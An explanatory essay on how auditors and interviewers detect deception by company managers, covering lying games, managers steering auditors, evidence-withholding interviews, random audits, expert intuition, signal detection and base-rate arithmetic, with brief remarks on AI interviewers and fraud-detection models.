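People can also learn how a deceiver thinks by playing one. In an experiment with 58 students, most of them business undergraduates, some played managers for two rounds and then became auditors, while the rest were auditors throughout. Each manager knew both parts of a company's earnings, such as 50 and 20, and could report any total to an auditor who knew only the 50. All the students then judged reports that managers had made in an earlier experiment, deciding whether each was true and estimating the real earnings. The former managers did better than the students who had only been auditors. In a second experiment, 39 students took a psychological test of how readily they see things from another person's point of view, and those with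 higher scores were better at detecting false earnings.

The researchers argue that accounting firms benefit from rehiring auditors who have worked as finance chiefs. They may be right, but two rounds of a game differ greatly from a career in a finance department. Former managers may also have done better simply because they had learned how much people tend to exaggerate in this game. That would be useful knowledge about managers' habits, but not a general skill at taking their perspective. An AI overseer could gain such knowledge by practising deception itself.

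### Liars who expect suspicion

A capable deceiver also thinks about what the investigator will find suspicious, whereas the deceiver discussed so far has had a fixed plan for the investigator to work out. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) modeled this reasoning mathematically in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* and tested the model with a game.

A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and tells a receiver how many of the ten are red. The receiver sees the mix in the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or challenges it. If the receiver accepts a report of *r* red marbles, the sender scores *r* points and the receiver scores 10 − *r*. If the receiver challenges a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver challenges a true report, the sender still scores *r*, and the receiver scores 5 points less than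 for accepting it.

Each player tries to finish as far ahead as possible. Accepting a report leaves the receiver with a lead of 10 − 2*r*, which is negative for large reports. Challenging gives a lead of 10 if the report is a lie and 5 − 2*r* if it is true. If *q* is the probability of a lie, a challenge is worthwhile when

10*q* + (5 − 2*r*)(1 − *q*) > 10 − 2*r*,

which simplifies to *q* > 5/(5 + 2*r*). For a report of two red marbles, the receiver should challenge only if a lie is more than 56% likely. For a report of seven, 26% is enough, because believing a large lie costs more.

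To estimate *q*, the receiver has to consider how often each draw occurs and what a sender would say after it:

*P*(true | report *r*) = *P*(draw *r*) × *P*(say *r* | draw *r*) / Σₖ *P*(draw *k*) × *P*(say *r* | draw *k*).

When people each draw ten marbles from a box that is half red, 11.7% of them get exactly seven red ones. If all of them report seven, and one in five of those who draw fewer also claims seven, then 59% of the claims of seven are lies. If people report the same way but only 20% of the marbles are red, fewer than one in a thousand actually draws seven, and over 99% of the claims are lies.

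A sender who can do the same calculation will claim less when the box has few red marbles. The receiver should then become more suspicious of modest claims, the sender should adjust again, and the reasoning may never settle. Oey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each player faces a mix of opponents, some who respond at random, some who think one step ahead, some two, and so on.

In the first experiment, 212 students played both sender and receiver against a computer that they believed was a person. As senders, they lied more when their draw was poor, and told bigger lies when the box made these plausible. As receivers, they took account of the other player's motive. When the box was 80% red, they most readily accepted reports of about 4.6 red marbles from senders who profited from red, and about 7.1 from senders who profited from blue.

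In the second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver could see only some of the marbles in the box, while the sender could see all of them and knew which ones the receiver saw. What the receiver saw explained about 12% of the variation in the size of the lies, compared with 0.3% for what the sender saw. People fit their lies to what the audience already believes, as WorldCom's staff did when they kept line costs at the level Arthur Andersen expected.

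The results suggest that reasoning about motive is an ordinary ability, which partly supports Johnson's idea that auditors bring it from everyday life. But receivers in the game are told exactly what the sender gains and how common each draw is. An auditor has to estimate both, and people seem to do this badly. According to *Deception in evidential reasoning*, people make substantial errors, including neglecting base rates, when they reason about one source that may be deceiving them. They do better when they also have independent reports.

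If managers adapt to auditors, their behavior should depend on what they think auditors are doing. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes a study that compared auditors who follow standard procedures with auditors who consider how managers might cheat, or how managers might react to the audit itself. Managers who learned they faced one of the more strategic kinds of auditor were less likely to commit fraud. Those who still committed it put more effort into hiding it, and it was harder to detect. So if auditors catch fewer frauds after telling managers about their approach, there may be less fraud, the remaining fraud may be better hidden, or both.

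### How deceivers steer auditors

A manager who knows that auditors look for risk can also present them with risks to examine. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) had 76 auditors review the accounts of an invented packaging company. Its managers had left out about $450,000 of staff pay, splitting the omission between two expense accounts to make it harder to see. This let the company beat analysts' profit forecast, which it would otherwise have missed.

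Some auditors also read a warning from management that the person in charge of long-term assets, such as buildings and equipment, had left and been replaced by someone with little accounting experience. For some, those asset accounts contained two easily found errors that cancelled each other out, while for the others the accounts had no errors.

Luippold scored auditors who missed the hidden pay at 0 and those who found it at 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of other places they wrongly suspected of error. This penalises auditors who list everything, since each false lead would take time to check in a real audit.

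| | Asset accounts clean | Easy errors in asset accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from management | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Warning about the asset accounts | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Auditors whom management had sent to clean accounts almost never found the missing pay efficiently. Those sent to accounts with errors did much better, presumably because the errors made them distrust the rest. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02). The comparison that matters most to a dishonest manager is between a warning about clean accounts and no warning. Auditors did worse with the warning (0.04) than without it (0.19), but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Where the accounts did contain errors, auditors did better with the warning (0.27) than without it (0.17), but that could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). The study therefore suggests that warned auditors do better if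 they find errors where they were sent, but it does not establish whether a warning helps or harms a dishonest manager. Luippold, Kida and colleagues later published the experiment in an accounting journal as *Managing audits to manage earnings* (2015).

The warning was true but incomplete, and a helpful manager might well have given it. An auditor who follows Johnson's strategy would have to ask why the manager mentioned this risk, and what the company's profit target gave the managers reason to hide elsewhere. But an auditor who treats every piece of help as a trick will learn nothing from honest managers.

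Fraud offenders' accounts suggest that many didn't need elaborate methods to deceive auditors. Researchers interviewed 23 people in Australia who had committed serious fraud at work and had dealt with auditors while doing it. They had felt safe because auditors ran much the same programme each time, concentrated on completing their procedures, assumed good faith, worked under commercial and time pressure, and were often inexperienced.

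The offenders had also manipulated the auditors personally. Some made themselves likeable, and others took advantage of the auditors' lack of time, overwhelmed them with confusing explanations, appealed for sympathy or became aggressive on purpose. Sullivan may have screamed at Cooper as a tactic too, but nobody can be sure.

People convicted of fraud may exaggerate how easily they fooled others, and offenders who were never caught may have used better methods. But the convicted offenders' complaint about predictability points to a weakness in this approach. An auditor who correctly guesses what a manager is hiding may still learn nothing by repeating last year's test, because the manager has had a year to prepare the paperwork for it.

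## Questions and tests that a deceiver has not prepared for

Investigators who choose their own questions and tests can make a deceiver's preparation useless. Most of the judges behind the 54% average accuracy for detecting lies could only watch or listen, so they could not choose what to ask or test.

### Interviews that caught nearly every cheat

In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues let experienced interrogators ask whatever they liked. In the first experiment, 33 students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes, each with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The researcher then left the room, which gave the students a chance to look at the answer sheet, and four students cheated.

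Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes an interrogator who trained police and soldiers and who interviewed 33 students, for about four minutes each, about whether they had cheated. The interrogator asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might cheat, and what they thought their partner would say in the next interview. The interrogator also threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. All four cheats confessed, no honest student did, and the interrogator judged all 33 correctly.

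In the second experiment, five American federal agents, each using their own style, interviewed 89 students for 3 to 18 minutes each. The student or the partner had cheated in 40 of these cases. The agents correctly judged whether anyone had cheated in 87 of the 89 cases (97.8%) and identified who had cheated in 95.5%.

The researchers then showed recordings to other students. The 136 who watched the first expert's interviews were right 79.1% of the time, and the 34 who watched a sample of the agents' interviews were right 93.6% of the time. So the experts' skill was largely in getting revealing answers, which untrained people could then interpret.

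An answer is revealing if liars give it more often than honest people do. By Bayes' rule,

odds of lying after the answer = odds before × *P*(answer | lying) / *P*(answer | honest).

Almost everyone will deny cheating if asked, so a denial barely changes the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of cheats and 6% of honest students become evasive when asked what their partner will say. A cheat is then ten times as likely to be evasive as an honest student. With 4 cheats among 33 students, evasiveness raises the odds that a student cheated from 4:29 to 40:29, or from a 12% chance to 58%.

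Confessions explain most of the agents' success. The agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cheating cases, with no false confessions. Someone who called every confessor guilty and everyone else honest would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews (93%), only four fewer than the agents and about the same as the students. The agents were clearly good at getting people to confess, but it is much less certain that they could recognise a cheat who kept denying it, because there were only six such cases.

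A finance chief who faces prison and has a lawyer is less likely to confess within minutes than a student who looked at a quiz answer. The experiments also tested only six interrogators, who knew what the students might have done, when they could have done it and who else was in the room. WorldCom's auditors had to work out what the wrongdoing was before they could ask anyone about it.

Milne and May warn in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* that accusatory interrogation also raises the risk of false confessions. None occurred in the 78 interviews where nobody had cheated, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be almost 4%. It could be higher in a real interrogation, which may last for hours.

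### Questions that do not help

The choice of questions matters far more than simply being able to ask them. In his research review *Active Deception Detection* (2014), Levine concluded that merely interacting with people and asking them questions gives about the same accuracy as watching them. When Levine, Blair and Clare compared three sets of interview questions in *Diagnostic Utility* (2014), accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%. In two of their other experiments, the questions misled federal investigators but not students. Levine said in Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014) that bad questions can make honest people appear guilty.

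Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, later gave four language models 67 of the transcripts from the expert interviews, along with the main ideas of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received relevant passages from research papers on the theory. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 71%, depending on the theory and on whether the models had the passages. Only five of the 67 students were lying, so calling everyone honest would have been 93% accurate. Even in the most precise setting, only about 12% of the models' judgments that a student was lying were correct.

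The students' scores are not comparable, because the researchers left out the interviews that ended in confessions. Five liars are also too few to establish how well any model can do. But the study also used four other sets of statements, and across all five sets, the choice of theory mainly changed how often the models judged statements to be lies. The share they judged true ranged from 32% to 88%, while their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. Reading about lie detection apparently did not help the models find evidence of lying, and the statements may not have contained any.

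### Holding back what the investigator knows

An interviewer who already has some evidence can look for deception without needing a confession. In the strategic use of evidence, a method psychologists developed for police interviews, the interviewer has suspects describe events before they learn what the interviewer knows. Liars tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts, while honest people tend to volunteer what they know. Withholding the evidence allows the interviewer to see this difference.

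Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, give the example of a suspect filmed collecting a package at a railway station. The interviewer first asks for a full account of the suspect's movements. The interviewer later mentions having information that the suspect was recently at the station, and describes the film, with the exact time and place, only at the end.

The method would work in much the same way at the garden-furniture company from the earlier example, whose managers may have invented sales. Suppose the books show a $900,000 sale to a new customer in December. The auditor has obtained a delivery list from the haulier, which shows no deliveries to that customer. Without mentioning the list, the auditor asks the sales manager to explain how the company handled its large December orders, from order to delivery.

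The auditor then asks about possible innocent explanations without revealing why they matter, such as whether any customers collected their own goods, whether the company used a second haulier, and whether everything on the December invoices had left the warehouse by the end of the month. An honest manager whose customer collected the furniture has every reason to say so, but one who invented the sale has to guess which answer the auditor can check, and may well say that the usual haulier delivered the furniture.

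Only then does the auditor reveal the evidence, starting with a vague statement from an unnamed source. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, describe a grid for planning this, which here might contain:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak source** | We have heard that there was a problem with some December deliveries. | We have heard that the $900,000 order may not have left the warehouse. |
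| **Strong source** | The haulier's records do not match your December sales. | The haulier's records show no delivery of the $900,000 order. |

At each stage, the manager can keep to the original story, which contradicts the list, or change it. Saying now that the customer collected the furniture would contradict the earlier answer. If the auditor had shown the list first, an honest manager and a dishonest one could both have said that the customer collected the furniture, and the auditor would have learned little.

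The same method can produce information the interviewer does not have. *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* describes an experiment on a crime with three phases, in which the interviewer had evidence about only the first two. The interviewer asked about each of those two phases without disclosing the evidence, then confronted the suspect with any contradictions, and finally asked about the third phase. Suspects interviewed this way revealed more new information than those who heard the evidence at the start, and also thought the interviewer knew more about the third phase.

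### How well contradictions reveal lies

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combined 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It measured, in standard deviations, how much more inconsistent liars were than truth-tellers. The last column converts each difference into an AUC, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| What the studies compared | Difference | Implied AUC |
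|---|---|---|
| Parts of the same statement | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Statements by the same person at different times | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| A statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 0.84 |

Contradicting the evidence was by far the best sign of lying, particularly when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late or gradually. An earlier analysis of eight studies found that liars and truth-tellers differed by 1.06 standard deviations on this measure. The difference for groups was not statistically significant. Liars were as consistent as truth-tellers from one interview to the next, perhaps because liars repeat a prepared story while honest people's memories vary.

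Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, conclude that the best general sign of lying is that people contradict the evidence or their own statements. The newer results support the usual advice to check statements against the evidence, but they give little reason to distrust someone just because their story has changed.

Even an AUC of 0.84 does not justify an accusation. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an interviewer who wrongly suspected 10% of honest people would catch about 54% of liars. If one person in ten were lying, about 38% of the suspicions would be correct. Honest people also contradict the evidence, for example by misremembering a date, so Brennen and Magnussen recommend treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

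Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports that expert questioning can reach 77% accuracy, and that withholding evidence raised accuracy to 85%. But Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that two laboratories have done most of the research, and one of those laboratories belongs to Granhag, a co-author of their review. The experiments also mostly use staged crimes, so the researchers know that the evidence is right, whereas an auditor's delivery list may be incomplete.

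Li and colleagues obtained a weaker result with 78 people in China who had no police experience. A third received instruction in the method, a third received the instruction and also practised on two AI suspects, and a third had no training. Each then interviewed a person who was lying or telling the truth about a staged case. Both trained groups drew more contradictions from the liars than the untrained group did. Those who had practised also judged more accurately than the untrained group, but their advantage over people who had only received instruction was not robust.

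The AI suspects, which ran on the language model GPT-3.5, were told to leave out or deny incriminating facts until the interviewer presented strong evidence. Trainees therefore practised on liars who behaved as the theory predicts. A liar who knows the method could instead admit every harmless fact from the start. The sales manager, for example, might volunteer that the new customer collects its own furniture. The auditor would then have to check that story with the customer or count the stock.

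### Questions without evidence

Interviewers who have no evidence to withhold can still ask questions that liars have not rehearsed. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed pairs of people separately. Lying pairs agreed less than honest pairs on questions they had not expected, such as where things were in a room. This difference identified truths and lies with 60% to 80% accuracy. On expected questions, lying and honest pairs agreed equally often. An auditor could ask the sales manager and the warehouse manager, in separate rooms, where the $900,000 of furniture stood before it left.

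Later studies mostly agreed, but in at least one, honest people were more consistent on both kinds of question. Given that finding and the uncertain result for groups in the table, disagreement between two managers is a rather weak sign of lying. Honest managers may also disagree because they saw the furniture on different days.

Another approach is to make lying harder, for example by asking people to tell their story backwards. Vrij and colleagues report that with such techniques, observers who knew which signs to look for reached 76% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who did not. Brennen and Magnussen consider this research too weak to use in practice because of publication bias and problems in study design.

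### Audits that managers cannot predict

Dishonest managers can also prepare for an audit test if they know about it in advance. If the auditor at the furniture company announces the stock count a week ahead, managers who invented sales can move the surplus furniture elsewhere. An unannounced count makes this much harder.

Varying which places and records auditors check has a similar effect. Suppose a company has 12 warehouses and its auditors count the stock at three of them each year. If they follow a fixed rota, a manager can hide missing stock for three years after a count with no risk of a visit. If they choose at random each year, the chance of at least one visit in those three years is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, for the same amount of work.

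Random checks also make it riskier to evade an anomaly detector by splitting a false entry into small ones. Suppose someone hides $50,000 in a ledger of 10,000 entries. If they use a single entry, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. If they use 50 entries of $1,000, the chance of including at least one rises to about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). But the auditor must still compare the sampled entry with evidence outside the ledger, because the entry itself looks normal.

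That comparison is most useful if the evidence comes from someone the manager does not control. Auditors can get such evidence through confirmation, which means writing directly to a customer or bank to ask, for example, how much the customer owes. A forged invoice does not hide a fake sale if the customer replies that it never ordered anything. The auditor has to find the customer's address independently and receive the reply directly, because a manager who controls either step could fake the reply. Confirmation also fails if the customer is part of the fraud.

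American auditing standards require auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable from year to year, but the offenders interviewed in Australia had found auditors predictable. When an auditor arrives unannounced, the right people may be away, and the client, who pays for the audit, may object to the disruption.

The 50% lower losses that ACFE found at organisations with surprise audits could come entirely from those organisations' other strengths. For example, suppose surprise audits have no effect, and there are equal numbers of well-run organisations, which lose an average of $40,000 to a fraud, and badly run ones, which lose $140,000. If 80% of the well-run organisations and 20% of the badly run ones carry out surprise audits, the average loss is $60,000 with surprise audits and $120,000 without them, which is a 50% difference.

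Surprise audits might also uncover small thefts that other organisations never notice, which would lower the typical recorded loss without preventing any large fraud. A company with many branches could test the effect by choosing at random which branches receive surprise visits and comparing their losses with those of the other branches, including losses discovered years later.

### What an AI interviewer would need

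To use these methods, a machine needs evidence that the person being questioned does not know it has. It also needs permission to question people and request records, and it must choose each question based on the last answer. A program that reads only the ledger and the manager's written explanations can do none of this. A language model with access to the haulier's list could probably plan the furniture interview, but it would have to avoid mentioning the list too early, even if the manager asked what it knew.

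*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) tested software that analysed applicants' faces and head movements in real job interviews. The software recognised deceptive answers significantly better than human interviewers did. However, it only watched the applicants, and the researchers relied on the applicants' own reports of whether they had been deceptive. Applicants who lied to the employer may also have lied in those reports. The researchers recommend using the software's results to choose follow-up questions rather than to reach a verdict.

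Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) used a voice agent at New York University to give 36 oral exams, partly to find out whether students could explain work they had handed in. The agent asked about each student's project and chose more detailed follow-up questions based on the answers (Fortune, 2026). Three language models graded each transcript separately and compared their assessments, which a final model used to set the grade. The exams tested understanding rather than honesty, so a student who could not explain a project may have copied it or may simply have been nervous. The agent also had no hidden evidence, since the students knew what they had handed in.

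Language models may be good at getting people to talk. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children gave more detailed answers about a staged event when a model had written the opening questions than when a person had. That could help an interviewer get the free account they need before revealing any evidence. But the children had no reason to lie, whereas a dishonest manager will try to say as little as possible.

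People may also respond differently when they know they are talking to a machine. The University of Twente's *Interrogation computers work ... if you believe they are human controlled* describes an experiment in which interrogation by computer worked if suspects believed a person was controlling it. If the method depends on suspects being nervous, an openly artificial interviewer may be less effective. Checking a manager's answer against a delivery list should be less affected, because a contradiction between the two does not depend on how the manager feels.

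An AI interviewer can also damage the evidence it is trying to collect. Milne and May report from ongoing research that people recall events less accurately after talking to AI systems that agree with their accounts and elaborate on them. If an AI auditor suggests to an honest warehouse worker that a lorry came on 19 December, the worker may later remember seeing it.

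## Learning from rare cases and deciding when to raise an alarm

Odd journal entries, evasive answers and contradictions are uncertain signs, so an auditor has to decide when they justify raising an alarm. Auditors decide partly by intuition, drawing on earlier cases. How far to trust that intuition depends on what those cases could have taught them.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying the fast, successful decisions of people such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman showed in much of his work how often people's intuitions are wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined their disagreements and found that they agreed on most points. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation matches a pattern in memory and brings the answer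 to mind.

In one example, nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular babies and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The signs later became the basis of a course for new nurses.

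Kahneman and Klein conclude that this kind of skill needs two conditions. The situation must offer signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, even if the expert cannot name them. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback. The nurses had both, because infected babies show early signs and the test result soon arrives.

People still have strong intuitions when the conditions for skilled intuition are missing, and these feel no different from skilled ones. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out, but results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, so several weak signs that all point the same way can make an investigator very sure.

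Kahneman and Klein write that auditors may be expert at judging hard figures, such as what customers owe, but much less skilled at judging signs of fraud. Their only source is a personal message from another psychologist, James Shanteau, so auditing is worth checking directly against the two conditions.

### The cases an auditor learns from

Auditing partly meets the first condition. A speaker's manner gives only weak cues to lying, but statements that contradict the evidence are a much better sign. Unlike firefighters, auditors face managers who try to remove the cues they look for. This need not prevent auditors from becoming skilled. Kahneman and Klein count poker, where opponents bluff, among the games in which people can develop real intuitive skill.

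The bigger problem is that auditors get little feedback, because known frauds are rare. In the dataset that Bao and colleagues released, 0.7% of company-years counted as fraudulent. An auditor who worked on five such companies a year for 24 years would cover 120 company-years and see an average of 0.84 known fraudulent ones. If each company-year were independent of the others, 43% of such auditors (0.993¹²⁰) would never encounter a known fraud. The real share would be higher, because many frauds last several years, which concentrates the fraudulent years in fewer companies.

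Surveys also suggest that auditors rarely encounter fraud. For *Fraud detection, redress and reporting by auditors*, Hassink, Meuwissen and Bollen (2010) surveyed all 1,218 audit partners at the 30 largest Dutch firms and received 296 usable replies. The partners encountered corporate fraud only occasionally, and the researchers concluded that an individual auditor would find it difficult to build expertise. Even large honest mistakes are uncommon. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes an experiment with 112 senior auditors, 26% of whom said they had never detected a material misstatement of any kind.

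The number of known cases may even be shrinking. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) judge American audit quality to be historically high because few public companies now have to materially correct their accounts. Either the accounts have improved or people are finding fewer of the false ones, and in both cases auditors have fewer examples to learn from.

The feedback auditors do get is one-sided. An auditor who suspects an honest company usually learns of the mistake fairly soon, when somebody produces an innocent explanation and the extra work has used up the budget, but an auditor who trusts a fraudulent company usually hears nothing. If Dyck and colleagues are right that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected, auditors will never learn about most of these misjudgments. The SEC's releases come out about four years after the accounts they concern,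 and by then the auditor may have moved to other clients.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked" for environments whose feedback teaches people the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example, which Kahneman and Klein repeat, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing in between, which infected the patients and made the suspicions come true. In auditing, misplaced trust can seem justified because an auditor who sees no need to check a figure will not discover that it was false.

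Fraud examiners are better placed to learn from their cases, because more of those cases involve fraud and some end in a confession or documentary proof. But they too may never find out which of the people they cleared were guilty.

### Learning not to be suspicious

If auditors learn mainly from suspicions that came to nothing, they should become less suspicious over time. Michael Shaub and Janice Lawrence reported this pattern in a 1999 study of auditors at different career levels. Hobson and colleagues summarise the finding as auditors becoming more reluctant sceptics with experience, because they learn that acting on a suspicion has many drawbacks and few rewards. Even finding a fraud can count against them. Mark Peecher, who worked on the earnings-call study with Hobson, points out in University of Illinois' *Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* that unless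 the client is new, people will ask why the auditor missed the fraud before.

Other research on experience is inconsistent. *Rank, Firm Culture, and Professional Skepticism* (2019) cites two studies in which more experienced auditors made more sceptical judgments and three in which they made less sceptical ones. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which junior staff were more sceptical than seniors. Auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical than those who knew nothing about the risk, but a high-risk rating did not make seniors more sceptical.

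How scepticism changes with experience may depend on the person. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, summarises a study in which auditors with low or average natural scepticism started out sceptical, became less so in mid-career and regained their scepticism by the time they were experienced managers. Naturally more sceptical auditors started out less sceptical than the others and became steadily more so. Experience alone therefore does not reliably make auditors less suspicious.

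The evidence about what supervisors reward is firmer. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested how auditors evaluate staff who have followed up an inconsistency in a client's records. The auditors gave good ratings to staff who found a misstatement, but significantly lower ratings to staff who did the same appropriate work and found an innocent explanation. According to IFAC's *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism*, this happened even when the supervisor had approved the extra work.

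In a 2019 follow-up with the same main title, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues found the penalty again in three studies. They tried to remove it by stating in the budget file that the overrun came from justified scepticism, but this did not help.

Ratings like these discourage enquiries that are well worth making. If one enquiry in ten finds a misstatement, an auditor who cares only about ratings will enquire only if the gain in ratings from one success is greater than the loss from nine failures.

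Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested a seemingly obvious remedy, rewarding justified enquiries that find nothing, with the 112 senior auditors. Each auditor read a scenario in which they were new to an audit team and had already made such an enquiry. Half then received a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. Next, they examined a client whose reported sales were growing while other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling slightly, moderately or severely, and decided whether the sales figures needed more investigation.

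The reward appeared to backfire. Auditors who received it tended to see it as luck that was unlikely to happen again, which made them less willing to take another risk. They recognised that a severe fall in customers did not fit the sales figures, but they were no more likely to act on it than on a slight fall, and were less willing to tell their manager. Part of this evidence is indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned the reward but not how auditors interpreted it. But auditors whose supervisors had previously rewarded them were more motivated to be sceptical, and the published version of the study reports that consistent rewards increase scepticism.

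Some supervisors reward justified enquiries that find nothing. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey in which 127 supervising auditors rated a junior colleague who had investigated a red flag and found an innocent explanation. Of the 19 supervisor characteristics the researchers examined, three were strongly linked to higher ratings: a habit of suspending judgment, having received such rewards themselves, and having worked where juniors and seniors consulted each other. With 19 characteristics, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance, so these links need confirming.

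Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a technique Klein devised for project planning that might also help audit teams. Team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. An audit team could imagine that the accounts it is about to approve have turned out to be false. Voicing a suspicion would then be part of the task, so nobody would have to risk their reputation to do it.

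### Separating ability from willingness to accuse

An auditor may miss frauds because they can't tell fraudulent companies from honest ones, or because they can tell the difference but need strong evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It represents how suspicious each company makes the auditor as a number. The numbers for honest companies form a bell curve, and those for fraudulent companies form another of the same width but with a higher average.

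Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is the point on the scale at which the auditor raises an alarm, measured from halfway between the peaks. A positive *c* means that the auditor is reluctant to accuse. With hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*,

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

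The calculation below is the author's own and uses rounded rates from Hobson and colleagues' study, in which experienced auditors judged earnings calls with or without a note about signs of discomfort.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 43% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 28% |
| *z*(*h*) | −0.176 | 0.524 |
| *z*(*f*) | −0.954 | −0.583 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.78 | 1.11 |
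| Threshold, *c* | 0.57 | 0.03 |

For the auditors without the note, *d*′ is −0.176 + 0.954 = 0.78, and *c* is half of 0.176 + 0.954, or 0.57. At face value, the note made auditors somewhat better at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones and much more willing to accuse. With the note, their threshold was almost exactly halfway between the peaks, which is the best place for it when half the companies are fraudulent and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

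The study had only 121 judgments, so these figures are very uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in *d*′ is −0.6 to 1.3, so the note may not have improved the auditors' ability at all. The interval for the fall in *c* is about 0.03 to 1.0, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals treat the judgments as independent, although 31 auditors made about four each, on only ten calls.

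Hobson and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this. The note had no reliable effect on overall accuracy (*p* = 0.54), but it affected judgments of fraudulent and honest companies differently (*p* = 0.05). The results are more encouraging for the individual sentences that auditors flagged. The same calculation gives a *d*′ of 0.21 without the note and 0.57 with it, though the sentences come from only five calls.

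### What happens when fraud is rare

Neither *d*′ nor *c* accounts for how many companies are fraudulent. *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* (2019) criticises research that compares automated lie detectors by such measures but ignores base rates and costs, which makes the detectors look more useful than they are when deception is rare.

To continue the author's calculation, suppose auditors judge 10,000 companies, 50 of which are fraudulent. This 0.5% base rate is close to the 0.7% rate of known fraud in Bao and colleagues' data.

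| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies flagged, out of 50 | 21.5 | 35 |
| Honest companies flagged, out of 9,950 | 1,691.5 | 2,786 |
| Precision | 1.26% | 1.24% |

The note raises the number of frauds caught by 13.5, but precision stays just over 1.2%. Before any alarm, the odds that a company is fraudulent are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alarm multiplies these odds by *h*/*f*, which is about 2.5 with or without the note, so the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 80 in both cases.

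Whether the note is worth using depends on what an alarm leads to. It adds about 81 honest companies for each extra fraud. If *p* is the chance that a company is fraudulent, acting on a suspicion is worthwhile when

*p* × (cost of missing a fraud) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of acting against an honest company).

At a precision of 1.24%, missing a fraud would have to cost about 80 times as much as a false alarm for an alarm to be worth raising. That is easily true if the alarm leads to a phone call to a customer, but much less likely if it leads to a formal investigation. Experienced auditors may therefore be sensible to hesitate before making an accusation, but their reluctance is a mistake when it also stops them from making a phone call.

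Auditors can therefore begin with cheap checks and go further only with the companies that fail them. Suppose the 2,821 companies flagged with the note go through a second check, which flags 80% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones. That leaves 28 frauds among 307 companies, a precision of 9%. A third check of the same quality leaves about 22 frauds among 50 companies, a precision of 45%. Together, the three checks have missed 28 of the original 50 frauds. This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but one forged contract could cause errors in all three.

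### What machines learn from fraud labels

A program can study far more cases than a person. Bao and colleagues' dataset contains 964 company-years of known fraud, more than a thousand times as many as the auditor with a 24-year career would expect to meet. But nobody can label a fraud that nobody has found. If *x* stands for everything the program knows about a company, then training teaches it to estimate

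*P*(known fraud | *x*) = *P*(fraud | *x*) × *P*(detection | fraud, *x*).

If the SEC caught the same share of frauds at every kind of company, the last factor would be constant and the program could still rank companies correctly. More of its flags would be correct than the measured precision suggests. Walker found that the best models had a precision of 3.5% in the top 1% of their lists. If a third of frauds are detected, regardless of the company, the true precision would be about 10.5%. The base rate would also triple, so the models' advantage over chance would stay the same.

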